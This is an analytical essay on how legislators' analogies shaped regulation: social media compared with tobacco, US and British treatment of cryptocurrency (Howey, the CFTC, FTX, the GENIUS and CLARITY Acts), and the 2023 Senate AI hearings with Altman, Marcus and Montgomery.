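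The evidence that social media causes harm is far weaker than the evidence that smoking does. By 1964, when the Surgeon General first reported that smoking caused lung cancer, studies had found that male smokers were about nine or ten times as likely as non-smokers to die of it. Zuckerberg cited the National Academies of Sciences, whose 2023 review didn't conclude that social media had changed adolescents' mental health across the population. Experiments have found small effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid about 35,000 American adults to take part in a study before the 2020 election. Those who gave up Facebook for six weeks felt better by 0.06 standard deviations, and those who gave up Instagram by 0.04.

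Supporters of regulation reply that such experiments miss the main harm, because a teenager who quits alone for six weeks loses touch with friends who are still online, and the benefit might come only if they all quit together. Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004 provides a better test. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared colleges that got it earlier with those that got it later, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. But they studied college students and an early Facebook without today's video feeds, so their findings may not apply to 13-year-old girls on Instagram.

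Coons gave Zuckerberg a different reply, saying that harm might not show up across the population but that he was looking at a room full of parents who had lost children. Both could be right, because a product can badly hurt a small minority while most people are unaffected or better off. A jury decides only whether it hurt one person. This pattern of harm is a better argument for lawsuits and protection for vulnerable users than for a ban on everyone of a certain age.

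Social media also has benefits that cigarettes lack. Graham, who had compared Facebook to cigarettes, said "We all use it", and Thom Tillis of North Carolina described how Facebook connected his 92-year-old mother with her great-grandchildren. Alcohol and cars are better comparisons in this respect, because the law tries to make their use safer without trying to end it.

The largest difference between tobacco and social media is that the Constitution allows a legislature to ban cigarettes but not a medium of speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation but didn't prove that the games caused harm. Whether social media causes harm therefore affects whether a law on it survives in court, as well as whether the law is a good idea.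 Legislators who say that social media is as harmful as tobacco may have to show a judge evidence as strong as the evidence against tobacco.

### What the health comparisons left out

The tobacco analogy first drew attention away from competition, though committee jurisdiction was partly responsible. John Thune of South Dakota told the Haugen hearing that Facebook's monopoly deserved attention but belonged to the Judiciary Committee. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming endorsed the tobacco comparison and in the same answer doubted that Congress should break up companies or treat them as utilities. Haugen also opposed a break-up, because she thought a separate Instagram would rank posts in the same way. She may have been right about ranking, but a dissatisfied teenager with several good alternatives would be better off than one whose friends are all on Instagram. The government's attempt to make Meta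 sell Instagram failed in November 2025, when a federal judge ruled that the company had no monopoly.

Privacy had been Congress's main complaint about the platforms before 2021. Blackburn told the Haugen hearing that she had filed her first privacy bill in 2012, and Klobuchar said Congress had done "nothing, zilch" to update the law in any major way. Markey's 1998 children's privacy act still protected only those under 13, because the industry had resisted his attempt to set the age at 16. Age limits can make privacy worse, since platforms have to collect more information to enforce them. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age.

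Legislators paid the least attention to adults. Haugen testified that the people who saw the most misinformation on Facebook were often recently widowed, divorced or new to a city. She also testified that Facebook's ranking system was spreading ethnic violence in Ethiopia, where the company's safety systems covered only two of six languages. A tobacco law would protect adults as well as children, at least with a label. Of the three state label laws, only Minnesota's also protects adults.

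## Cryptocurrency as a security, a commodity, gambling or money

US financial regulators have to decide what kind of thing cryptocurrency is, because that determines who oversees it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates wheat futures, the Treasury and bank supervisors oversee money, and the states handle most gambling. Since 2013, companies, agencies and members of Congress have argued over which category cryptocurrency belongs in. By December 2026 Congress had settled the question for only one kind of token.

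A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what. Many computers keep copies and follow the same rules for adding to it, so no single bank has to maintain it. A token is a unit that the record assigns to an owner, who can transfer it by signing with a secret digital key. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, has no issuer, and nobody promises to buy it back. Most later tokens came from a company or a small group of programmers, who kept some, sold others to raise money and said they would build software that made the tokens useful.

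A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its price fixed, nearly always at one dollar. In the usual design the issuer takes a dollar for each token, puts the money in bank deposits or short-term government debt, keeps the interest and promises to pay the dollar back on request. Traders use stablecoins to move in and out of other tokens without waiting for a bank, and some people use them to send money abroad. The price can fall if holders doubt the reserves. In March 2023 USDC, one of the two largest stablecoins, fell below 90 cents over a weekend because $3.3 billion of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

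### Digital cash and the early internet

On 18 November 2013, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held what it called the first congressional hearing on virtual currencies. A month earlier, federal agents had shut down Silk Road, an online market where customers paid in bitcoin for illegal drugs and forged documents. In the transcript, *Beyond Silk Road* (2014), the chairman, Thomas Carper of Delaware, described virtual currency as "digital cash". Patrick Murck, a lawyer for the Bitcoin Foundation, also treated it as money, describing bitcoin as a store of value and a payment network that needed no intermediaries (Murck 2013, in *Beyond Silk Road*).

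Jennifer Shasky Calvery, a government witness who ran FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, compared bitcoin with other ways of sending money. Bitcoin had handled about $8 billion in transactions over the preceding 12 months, against $145 billion for PayPal and $81 billion for Western Union in 2012. In March 2013 her bureau had already told firms that exchanged virtual currency to register, guard against laundering and report suspicious transactions, as other money transmitters do.

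Carper had asked his staff about the early days of the internet, when people worried about crime and nobody imagined YouTube or Christmas shopping online. "Is this a good corollary or not?" he asked the witnesses. Shasky Calvery called the analogy "an apt one" and said that regulators had to control criminals while keeping the burden on innovators small. Edward Lowery of the Secret Service said his agency had started with counterfeiters in 1865 and moved on to credit card fraud and then computer crime. He saw virtual currency as another tool for the same kind of criminal.

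The comparison with the internet can't have produced FinCEN's rules, which were eight months old by then. Nor did it lead to the hands-off treatment that Congress had mostly given online services in the 1990s. Shasky Calvery used it to defend registration. A House subcommittee was friendlier to the technology in March 2016, when it held a hearing on digital currency as part of its "Disrupter Series" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2016). In February 2018, Christopher Giancarlo, the CFTC's chairman, used the analogy to argue for a light touch. He told the Senate Banking Committee that "do no harm" had been the right approach to the internet and would be right for blockchains too, although he thought the currencies themselves needed closer attention where they attracted ordinary investors.

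Rules against money laundering help the police follow money, but they give buyers no information about the token. A firm could register with FinCEN, report every suspicious transfer and still sell its customers a worthless token.

### Orange groves and tokens

Securities law addresses that gap. Its leading case involved the W. J. Howey Company, which sold strips of orange grove in Florida, many of them to guests at its own resort hotel. It also offered a service contract, usually for ten years, under which a sister company would tend the trees, sell the fruit and pay out a share of the profits. Most buyers lived in other states and knew nothing about growing oranges, and they couldn't enter the grove to sell the crop without the company's consent. Howey told them that profits had reached 20 per cent in one season. It had filed nothing with the SEC because it considered itself to be selling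 land.

In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946), the Supreme Court held that Howey was selling an "investment contract", one of the items in the Securities Act's list of securities. The test has four parts:

1. Someone invests money.
2. The money goes into a common enterprise.
3. The investor expects a profit.
4. The profit is to come solely from the efforts of other people.

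Later courts have read "solely" loosely and asked whether the efforts that matter most are someone else's. The test is in effect a comparison with a company share, written as a checklist so that a seller can't escape it by calling the product something else. The Justice Department relied on that breadth in its brief for *SEC v. Edwards*, a case about pay telephones that a company sold to investors and then leased back from them. The Supreme Court ruled for the SEC in 2004.

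Kik, a Canadian messaging company, sold a token called Kin in 2017 and raised about $100 million, more than half of it from Americans. The SEC sued, and in September 2020 a federal judge in New York applied the *Howey* test. Buyers had paid money, which met the first part. Kik pooled the proceeds and spent them on building its business, and all Kin rose or fell in value together, so there was a common enterprise. Kik had told audiences that the supply of Kin was limited and that its price would rise with demand, which led buyers to expect a profit. They could do almost nothing with Kin when it went on sale, so any rise in its price depended on Kik keeping its promise to create services that would accept it.

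Kik argued that Kin was a currency for its users to spend. That might have been a good defence a few years later, if there had been services where they could spend it. The judge ruled for the SEC, and Kik paid a $5 million penalty.

If Kik had registered the sale, it would have had to describe its business and managers, set out the risks, explain how it would spend the money and supply audited accounts. It would then have had to publish annual and quarterly reports. A company can avoid most of this by selling only to wealthy investors under an exemption. A buyer in an illegal unregistered sale can sue to get the money back. The SEC doesn't judge whether an investment is good, so a registered token could still be a bad investment.

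The industry had two reasonable complaints about these duties. First, company accounts don't tell a token's buyer who can change the software, or how many tokens the founders hold and when they may sell them. Second, platforms that let people trade securities also have to register, and some tokens have no issuer that could file anything.

That raised the question of whether a token resembles the contract in Howey or only the land. William Hinman, a senior SEC official, said in a June 2018 speech that a token on its own was no more a security than the orange groves had been. He also said a network might become so decentralised that buyers no longer relied on any particular person or group, and he thought ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had already reached that point. In July 2023 a federal judge ruled in the SEC's case against Ripple that the company had sold investment contracts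 when it sold its XRP token directly to institutions, but not when it sold XRP to anonymous buyers on exchanges, who couldn't know whose tokens they were getting. Another judge on the same court rejected that distinction within weeks.

### A commodity like wheat

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission declared bitcoin a commodity in 2015. The legal definition names wheat, cotton and other farm products, but also covers almost anything on which people trade futures. Bitcoin fits this definition better than it fits the *Howey* test for securities, because no company's efforts determine its price.

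Classing a cryptocurrency as a commodity gives customers little protection. The CFTC supervises futures exchanges closely, but in spot trading, where buyers pay and receive the goods immediately, it can mostly act only against fraud and manipulation. This made sense for grain, because a farmer and a miller both know wheat and neither needs a federal licence to do business. An exchange that holds tokens for millions of amateurs is much more like a stockbroker, but a spot exchange for bitcoin needed no licence from the CFTC or the SEC.

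Treating cryptocurrency as a commodity also meant a smaller regulator, since the CFTC had about 700 staff in 2024 and the SEC had nearly 5,000. It also moved the subject to the agriculture committees, which had good reason to welcome it.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the FTX exchange, was the most prominent advocate of treating cryptocurrency as a commodity. He testified to Congress three times between December 2021 and May 2022, arguing that the CFTC should take the leading role in regulating it. In August 2022 Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, introduced a bill to give the CFTC authority over spot trading in digital commodities. Bankman-Fried, a major political donor, supported the bill.

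FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried had lent it to his own trading firm. He was due before the House Financial Services Committee on 13 December, but police in the Bahamas arrested him the night before. John Ray, the liquidator who had earlier handled Enron's bankruptcy, testified in his place and called the scheme "old-fashioned embezzlement". The next day the actor Ben McKenzie, a critic of the industry, told the Senate Banking Committee that cryptocurrency was the largest Ponzi scheme in history.

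Each side used FTX to argue for the classification it already preferred. Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's chairman, told the Senate Agriculture Committee that LedgerX, a derivatives business and the only part of FTX his agency regulated, had kept its customers' money safe, and he asked for power to regulate spot markets. Those who thought most tokens were securities answered that the law already forbade what FTX had done.

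Neither argument depended much on what a token is. Brokers can steal customers' wheat as well as their shares, and the remedy in both markets is to make brokers keep customers' assets apart from their own. FTX's main exchange was also in the Bahamas, where an American registration rule might not have reached it. FTX's collapse ended the Stabenow-Boozman bill, largely because of who had supported it, but members put the same remedy into later bills.

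### Gambling in Britain

British legislators took a different approach. On 14 November 2022, three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the House of Commons Treasury Committee heard witnesses from Ripple, Binance, Galaxy Digital and the trade body CryptoUK (*Oral evidence*, 2022). On 7 December it heard members of a consumer panel, a journalist from The Athletic and officials from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator.

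The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Regulating Crypto* (2023), published on 17 May, strongly recommended that the government regulate retail trading and investment in "unbacked" tokens as gambling. These tokens, such as bitcoin and ether, have no reserves behind them. The committee argued that trading in them was more like gambling than a financial service because they had no intrinsic value, their prices swung widely and the trading served "no useful social purpose". It also worried that regulation by the FCA would create a "halo" effect, persuading people that the activity was safer than it was. The trade body CryptoUK (2023) called the committee's claims "unhelpful, false".

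Competition over jurisdiction influenced the gambling comparison less than any other in the cryptocurrency debate. The Treasury Committee scrutinises the Treasury and the FCA, but it recommended that a large new market go to the Gambling Commission, which answers to a different department.

The government's reply, which the House of Commons Treasury Committee published that July, said that the Treasury "firmly disagrees". Andrew Griffith, the minister responsible, said that international bodies had recommended treating cryptocurrency like other finance, that a British exception might drive firms abroad, and that gambling rules weren't designed to stop insider dealing or market manipulation. The reply also listed problems at FTX, including mixed-up customer funds, conflicts of interest and excessive borrowing, and said that the Gambling Commission had neither the mandate nor the expertise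 to deal with them.

Both sides appealed to the principle that the same risk should bring the same regulatory outcome, but they had different risks in mind. The government was worried about dishonest or reckless exchanges, and it was right about those, because betting law wouldn't have caught FTX's failings. The committee was worried about customers who lose their savings on an honest exchange. Financial regulation does little for those customers beyond warning them.

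Classifying cryptocurrency as gambling would have brought in rules such as schemes that let addicts bar themselves and a ban on betting with credit cards. If the government had also taxed it as gambling, traders would have received a tax cut, because British gamblers pay no tax on their winnings, while investors in cryptocurrency pay tax on their gains.

Ministers went ahead with regulating crypto as finance, though some of the new marketing rules resemble those for gambling. From October 2023 the FCA required risk warnings and a 24-hour wait for first-time buyers, and banned bonuses for referring a friend, all based on its existing rules for high-risk investments. Regulations of 4 February 2026 then created the full regime. According to the law firm Linklaters, firms will need authorisation and may commit a crime if they operate without it, selling tokens to the public is illegal unless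 an exemption applies, and there are rules against market abuse. The FCA expects the regime to start on 25 October 2027.

### Libra, banknotes and money-market funds

In the United States, Facebook did more than any other company to make legislators think about tokens as money. In June 2019 it announced Libra, a stablecoin backed by a basket of national currencies, which it planned to run with other companies and offer to its more than two billion users. David Marcus, who led the project, told the Senate Banking Committee in July that people would use Libra like cash, spending it or sending it to their families, and wouldn't hold it as they held shares. The comparison had a legal benefit, because a purchase made without expecting a profit fails the third part of the *Howey* test.

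Members of Congress discussing Libra, Facebook's proposed cryptocurrency, mostly used analogies to describe the company. Sherrod Brown of Ohio likened Facebook to a toddler who had got hold of a book of matches. In the House, Brad Sherman of California said that Libra might endanger America more than the attacks of 11 September 2001 had. Mark Zuckerberg testified in October and promised not to launch Libra without the approval of American regulators.

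The hearings produced two drafts. One, from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, would have banned the largest technology platforms from issuing digital currencies. The other, which Sylvia Garcia and Lance Gooden of Texas introduced in November 2019, would have classed coins like Libra as securities because a manager chose the assets backing them, much as a fund manager chooses a fund's investments. Neither became law. Libra failed anyway, because Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and others left in October 2019, days after two senators had warned some of them in writing to expect closer scrutiny if they stayed. In early 2022, Facebook's group sold what remained of the project.

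By 2021 other stablecoins had grown quickly. At a hearing that June, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts compared cryptocurrency to the "wildcat" notes that private banks issued before the Civil War. The United States had no national paper money then, and people paid with notes from hundreds of these banks. A note might be worth 98 cents on the dollar near the bank and less far away, and merchants used printed guides to check values and spot forgeries. Some banks failed, leaving their notes worth little. Warren recalled that the federal government had taxed the notes out of existence and replaced them with a national currency. The economist Gary Gorton and the lawyer Jeffery Zhang made the same comparison at length that year in *Taming Wildcat Stablecoins*. They suggested bringing issuers into the insured banking system, or having the Federal Reserve issue a digital dollar.

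The history is less damning than the word "wildcat" suggests. In the 1980s Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that most losses came from falls in the price of the state bonds that backed the notes, and that fraud caused fewer. If they were right, the quality of the backing matters most.

Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell told the House in July 2021 that stablecoins were like money-market funds and bank deposits but without the rules. A money-market fund invests in safe short-term debt and tries to keep each share worth a dollar. In September 2008 one of the oldest, the Reserve Primary Fund, fell to 97 cents a share because it had lent to Lehman Brothers, and investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them. In November 2021 a group of regulators led by the Treasury favored the comparison to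 bank deposits and recommended that Congress allow only insured banks to issue stablecoins.

### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, took some rules from each of these relatives and left others behind.

| Stablecoin as | The older rules | The GENIUS Act |
|---|---|---|
| A national bank's note (from 1863) | Backing in US government bonds; a licence from the Comptroller of the Currency | Backing in cash, deposits and short-term government debt; the Comptroller licenses the non-bank issuers that take a federal licence |
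| A money-market fund share | Safe short-term assets; disclosure to investors; interest for holders; SEC oversight | Safe short-term assets; monthly reports on reserves; no interest from the issuer; not a security |
| A bank deposit | Deposit insurance; loans from the Federal Reserve in a crisis | No insurance; holders come first if the issuer goes bankrupt |

An issuer must hold at least a dollar of reserves for each dollar of tokens. Treasury debt in the reserves must mature within 93 days. Such debt hardly changes in price, which deals with Rolnick and Weber's problem. The issuer must publish its fees and its procedures for "timely redemption", but the Act sets no deadline for redemption. It still allows reserves in ordinary bank deposits, the weakness that hurt USDC in 2023. The Act takes effect by January 2027 at the latest.

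Libra also influenced the law. Congress let large public companies whose main business isn't finance issue a stablecoin only if the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurance agency all agree. This replaced the ban proposed in 2019.

The ban on interest doesn't follow from any comparison, since money-market funds exist to pay interest and many bank accounts pay it too. Banks wanted the ban because they feared customers would move deposits into stablecoins. The ban applies to issuers but doesn't clearly stop an exchange from paying customers "rewards" for holding another company's stablecoin, as Coinbase did. Banks spent the next year trying to close that gap.

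John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, later described the Act's approach as "light-touch" (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The Act was much more demanding than anything Congress asked of internet companies in the 1990s. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, and the House by 308 to 122.

### From FIT21 to the CLARITY Act

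The House combined the security and commodity classes for tokens without reserves when it passed the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21) on 22 May 2024, by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favour. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman, objected that the bill would undo decades of precedent under *Howey*. The Senate never voted on it.

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, followed in the next Congress and passed the House on 17 July 2025 by 294 to 134. Under the bill, a token could start under the SEC and end up under the CFTC. According to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary by the bill-tracking site Amendment, the move happens when someone certifies that the blockchain is "mature", which roughly means that nobody controls it. One measure is whether any person or group holds 20 per cent or more of the tokens. Spot exchanges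 would register with the CFTC and keep customers' assets separate.

The Senate split the work between two committees, and each wrote its own definition. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the definition in the Agriculture Committee's draft depended on whether people could transfer the token without an intermediary, a different test from the House's. Senate Republicans merged the committees' bills in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text*, 2026), producing a text of more than 600 pages.

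The CLARITY Act failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when it received 49 of the 60 votes it needed, with 50 against. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News. Democrats then won control of Congress in November, and the bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless the outgoing members pass it (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming was still promoting it in mid-November and said it closed a loophole Democrats had complained of (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). Passage before January was "possible but unlikely", according to a study co-written by the crypto exchange Bybit and reported in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026).

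### Turf, money and the comparison

Competition over agency jurisdiction explains much of this. Each of the two Senate committees wrote a bill that gave work to the agency it oversees, and the merged bill gave work to both. The choice of regulator was also the industry's main concern. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill would have given most of the control to the much smaller CFTC, and that critics saw this as a way to avoid scrutiny, which company executives denied. The SEC's position changed with the presidency. Under Gensler it sued Coinbase in 2023 for running an unregistered exchange, and under President Trump it dropped the case in February 2025. The tokens and the *Howey* test were the same in both years, so the comparison with a share can't explain the change. Broadband followed the same pattern when control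 of the Federal Communications Commission changed.

Fairshake, a political fund that Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz largely paid for, spent about $130 million with its allies on the 2024 elections. About $40 million of that went to defeating Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had been slow to move the industry's bills. Most of the fund's advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost, and seven months later the Senate passed the GENIUS Act with 18 Democratic votes. Members may have supported the bill because they feared the fund, but the Republicans' winning the White House and both chambers is at least as plausible an explanation.

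The CLARITY vote counts against the money explanation. The industry spent heavily again in 2026, but Davis-Diver's *The Big Crypto Whiff* (2026) points out that its unparalleled spending on the midterms failed to buy the Senate vote. A month earlier, Davis-Diver's *Crypto Democrats Are Ghosting the Industry* (2026) had described how moderate Democrats, the industry's allies in 2025, were drifting away. Their objections had little to do with what a token resembles, and one concerned the cryptocurrency business owned by the president's family. Some members wanted to bar senior officials from profiting from tokens, which Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Bill Languishes in Senate, Leaving Tiny CFTC in Limbo* lists among the sticking points. The day before the vote, PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) reported that banks were still fighting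 crypto firms. A crypto lobbyist told Fortune (2026) in July that "the votes are there, but the election politics are louder".

Rival interests stopped the bill, but its design is harder to explain without the comparison. A committee that wanted only to move tokens to the CFTC could have declared them all commodities in one sentence. The House instead wrote a test of whether anybody controls the blockchain, which restates the fourth part of *Howey*. Once no promoter's efforts matter, the buyer is no longer like a guest at Howey's hotel. Hinman had made that argument in 2018, and FIT21 added a 20 per cent threshold. The test is also inconvenient for the industry, since a company that keeps a large share of its own tokens may fail it.

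Court rulings provide further evidence that analogies matter apart from political interests. Judges have no committee seats to protect and receive no money from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. They still disagreed over Ripple's sales, because they disagreed about how closely an anonymous trade on an exchange resembles the sale of orange groves in SEC v. W.J. Howey Co., the 1946 case that defined an investment contract.

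### What dropped out

The gambling analogy had almost no effect on American cryptocurrency bills. Members of Congress used the word "gambling" as an insult, and Gensler compared stablecoins to poker chips in a casino, but none of the main bills limited losses or let addicts bar themselves from trading. Gambling law is mostly state law, and the committees that handled these bills would have gained nothing from the comparison.

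Congress left out two remedies that came with the money analogy, deposit insurance and the rule that only banks may issue. The wildcat banking era, which had served as a comparison, ended with the government issuing the currency itself. But in January 2025 Trump forbade federal agencies to develop a digital dollar, and that July the House narrowly passed a bill to ban one.

The SEC's retreat in 2025 removed most of the pressure on issuers to register their tokens. The CLARITY Act would have let a company raise up to $75 million a year with shorter disclosures than a share offering requires. With the bill stalled, issuers can avoid even those disclosures unless the SEC changes its position again, and spot exchanges still have no federal market regulator. From January 2027 a federal rule will cover the assets backing a stablecoin bought on an exchange, but a customer who buys bitcoin there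 must still rely on state licences, fraud laws and the money-laundering rules that FinCEN announced in 2013.

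## The United States Senate's AI hearings, 2023 to 2024

By the time Congress turned to AI, many senators regretted how it had treated social media. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first of a series of hearings on rules for AI. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by software that imitated his voice.

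The transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records three witnesses: Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and often criticised the industry. Thirteen senators spoke.

### The lesson of social media

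Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice over social media and "failed to seize that moment". At least five other senators made a similar point. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, recalled the reasoning behind Section 230 that the industry was new and the government should get out of its way. He didn't want to repeat that approach.

Unlike most analogies for AI, the comparison with social media mainly concerns Congress, so it can hold even if a chatbot is nothing like Facebook. But the senators were describing two different mistakes: Congress gave internet companies immunity by passing Section 230, and it mostly failed to pass laws on privacy and children's safety. Congress could avoid repeating the first by giving AI companies no immunity, but to avoid the second it needed new rules quickly, before anyone knew much about the technology. Durbin blurred the two further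 when he said Congress had absolved the industry "for a period of time", because Section 230 has no expiry date.

Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also wanted companies to be liable for harm, and the most dangerous uses to be limited or banned. He borrowed the idea of "nutrition labels" from food law to tell users how far they could trust a system. Altman and Marcus both liked the idea, but Marcus pointed out that nobody could properly measure a model's accuracy without knowing its training data, because the model might have memorised the answers to the test.

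Amy Klobuchar told Altman that her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and that the tweet had directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Altman said it was tempting to compare ChatGPT to social media, "but this is not social media". He argued that a ChatGPT user works alone, can check or change the text, and needs another service to spread it. He said OpenAI could also watch for accounts that produced such tweets in bulk.

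Altman was right about how a falsehood spreads, but on liability the difference counts against OpenAI. Users write the posts on Facebook, whereas OpenAI's own model made up the address. Marcus later made the same distinction to Lindsey Graham, between reproducing content and generating it.

Altman also said that OpenAI ran no advertisements and had so few chips that it would prefer people to use its products less. When Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether OpenAI would ever run advertisements, Altman answered, "I wouldn't say never." The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which weakened this part of his case.

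### Printing press or atom bomb

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or more like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said nobody in the room knew, because the answer depended partly on what Congress did.

Senator Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman said in his opening statement that it could be "a printing press moment", and a few minutes later he suggested that the government license the development and release of the most capable models. That proposal fits badly with the analogy. English law required printers to get official approval until Parliament let the last licensing act lapse in 1695, and the American guarantee of a free press owes much to hostility towards such licensing. The atom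 bomb analogy suggests government ownership, since Congress gave the government ownership of the country's bomb material in 1946, but no senator proposed to nationalise AI. Hawley's question conveyed how much was at stake but didn't point to a remedy.

The nuclear comparison became more specific when senators discussed international rules. Marcus had called for something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to do neutral research on AI safety. Durbin described CERN as "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose", and asked which American agency could meet the challenge. CERN runs particle accelerators and has no regulatory powers, so Durbin was treating Marcus's proposed research laboratory as a regulator. Marcus went along with this and recommended a Cabinet-level body, and perhaps an international one.

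Durbin then set CERN and the nuclear examples aside, because government had been involved in those "from day one", at least in the United States. He said AI was innovation without a clear boundary, and an American agency couldn't control what came from abroad. Altman returned to the nuclear example, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. He admitted that a similar approach to AI sounded naive, but he thought it could work because few companies made the necessary chips and the United States had power over them. Six days later he and two colleagues published the proposal on OpenAI's website.

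Durbin's objection was good. The IAEA inspects under agreements with governments, which already control the nuclear sites in their territory, whereas in 2023 private companies built the leading AI models and governments knew little about their work. Altman's point about chips partly answers this, because governments can track physical chips.

### Graham's three comparisons

Graham, the committee's senior Republican, went from analogy to remedy more directly than anyone else. He explained Section 230 by saying that a person can sue someone who slanders them, but Congress had decided that they couldn't sue the company whose billboard displayed the slander. Then he described a mother who complains three times to a social media company that bullies are tormenting her child. The company has promised to prevent bullying but never answers, the child dies by suicide and the mother can't sue. All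 three witnesses agreed that companies should be liable when AI harms people, and Altman said OpenAI wasn't claiming immunity.

The billboard analogy was imprecise, because in ordinary libel law a billboard company that leaves a libel up after a complaint may be liable, as a bookshop may. Graham's bullying story therefore supports liability after notice, which Congress left out in 1996.

He then listed three ways to protect consumers from any product: statutes, courts and agencies. He returned to Hawley's comparison with the atom bomb, saying that nuclear weapons had put a cloud over humanity but that nuclear power might help with climate change. Nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he said, and he asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," said Altman.

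Graham's last analogy was a ladder. He said that people can sue the maker of a faulty ladder and that there are standards for making one. The law treats most consumer products this way, and nobody needs a federal licence to make ladders. But Graham went straight from the ladder to the idea of an agency that could issue a licence and take it away. He seems to have wanted every remedy at once, and to have used a familiar object to illustrate each.

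The order of events also suggests that the comparison with nuclear reactors didn't lead to the licensing proposal. Altman had proposed licensing in his opening statement, before Graham mentioned nuclear power. In July 2023 Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to license the largest online platforms, and the following January he listed much the same remedies for social media, this time comparing it to cigarettes and guns. The reactor comparison may still have helped to persuade others. Near the end of the hearing Peter Welch of Vermont said that nobody builds a reactor without a licence and that AI should be the same, and Altman called this "a great analogy".

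Neither senator mentioned that Congress limits what a nuclear operator must pay after an accident. Graham wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, so part of nuclear law would have worked against him. Other comparisons also came with rules that nobody discussed:

| Comparison | Who made it | Remedy it supported | What the older rules also involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Graham | Standards and lawsuits | No licence to make one |
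| Nuclear plant | Graham, Welch | A licence that an agency can withdraw | A limit on damages |
| New medicine | Marcus | Outside review before mass release | Approval for a stated use |
| Cars | Booker | Specialised agencies | Makers certify that their own cars meet the standards |
| Railways and Wall Street | Welch | An independent commission | Control of railway fares; disclosure to investors |
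| UN climate panel | Christopher Coons | A shared scientific account of the risks | No power to regulate |
| Napster | Marsha Blackburn | Consent and payment for musicians | Court orders against the service |

### Medicines, songs and IBM's dissent

John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Marcus began with a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for any product that would reach 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that could recall products already in use, and more money for AI safety research. Under his plan, developers would have to convince outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. He later suggested that companies could release a system to one million or 10 million people before 100 million, much as drug trials start small.

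Marcus's own example, Auto-GPT, shows a weakness in the drug comparison. Auto-GPT, which frightened him, was a free program that outsiders had built on OpenAI's models. It let a model use the internet and write code with little supervision. An official who had approved the underlying model might never have seen Auto-GPT, whereas patients rarely turn an approved drug into something else. He proposed that an outside agency review products like Auto-GPT as well. That is reasonable for a company's product, but harder to apply to free software that anyone can copy.

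Blackburn compared AI's copying of music to Napster, the music-sharing service that had cost artists a lot of money around 2000. She had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and received a version of his "Simple Man", and she told Altman, "we've lived through Napster". She wanted him to promise not to train models on songs without permission, and she asked about SoundExchange, which collects digital radio royalties for musicians. Altman hadn't heard of it. He said creators should benefit from AI but promised no particular payment. The comparison made clear who loses money and who should pay, but it had little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

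Montgomery opposed the nuclear model. She called AI "just a tool" and asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest. For example, companies would have to assess systems for bias and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so". She was more open to licences, saying "some of them, potentially, yes". She argued that existing agencies could already act in their own fields and that waiting for a new one might delay work on present harms.

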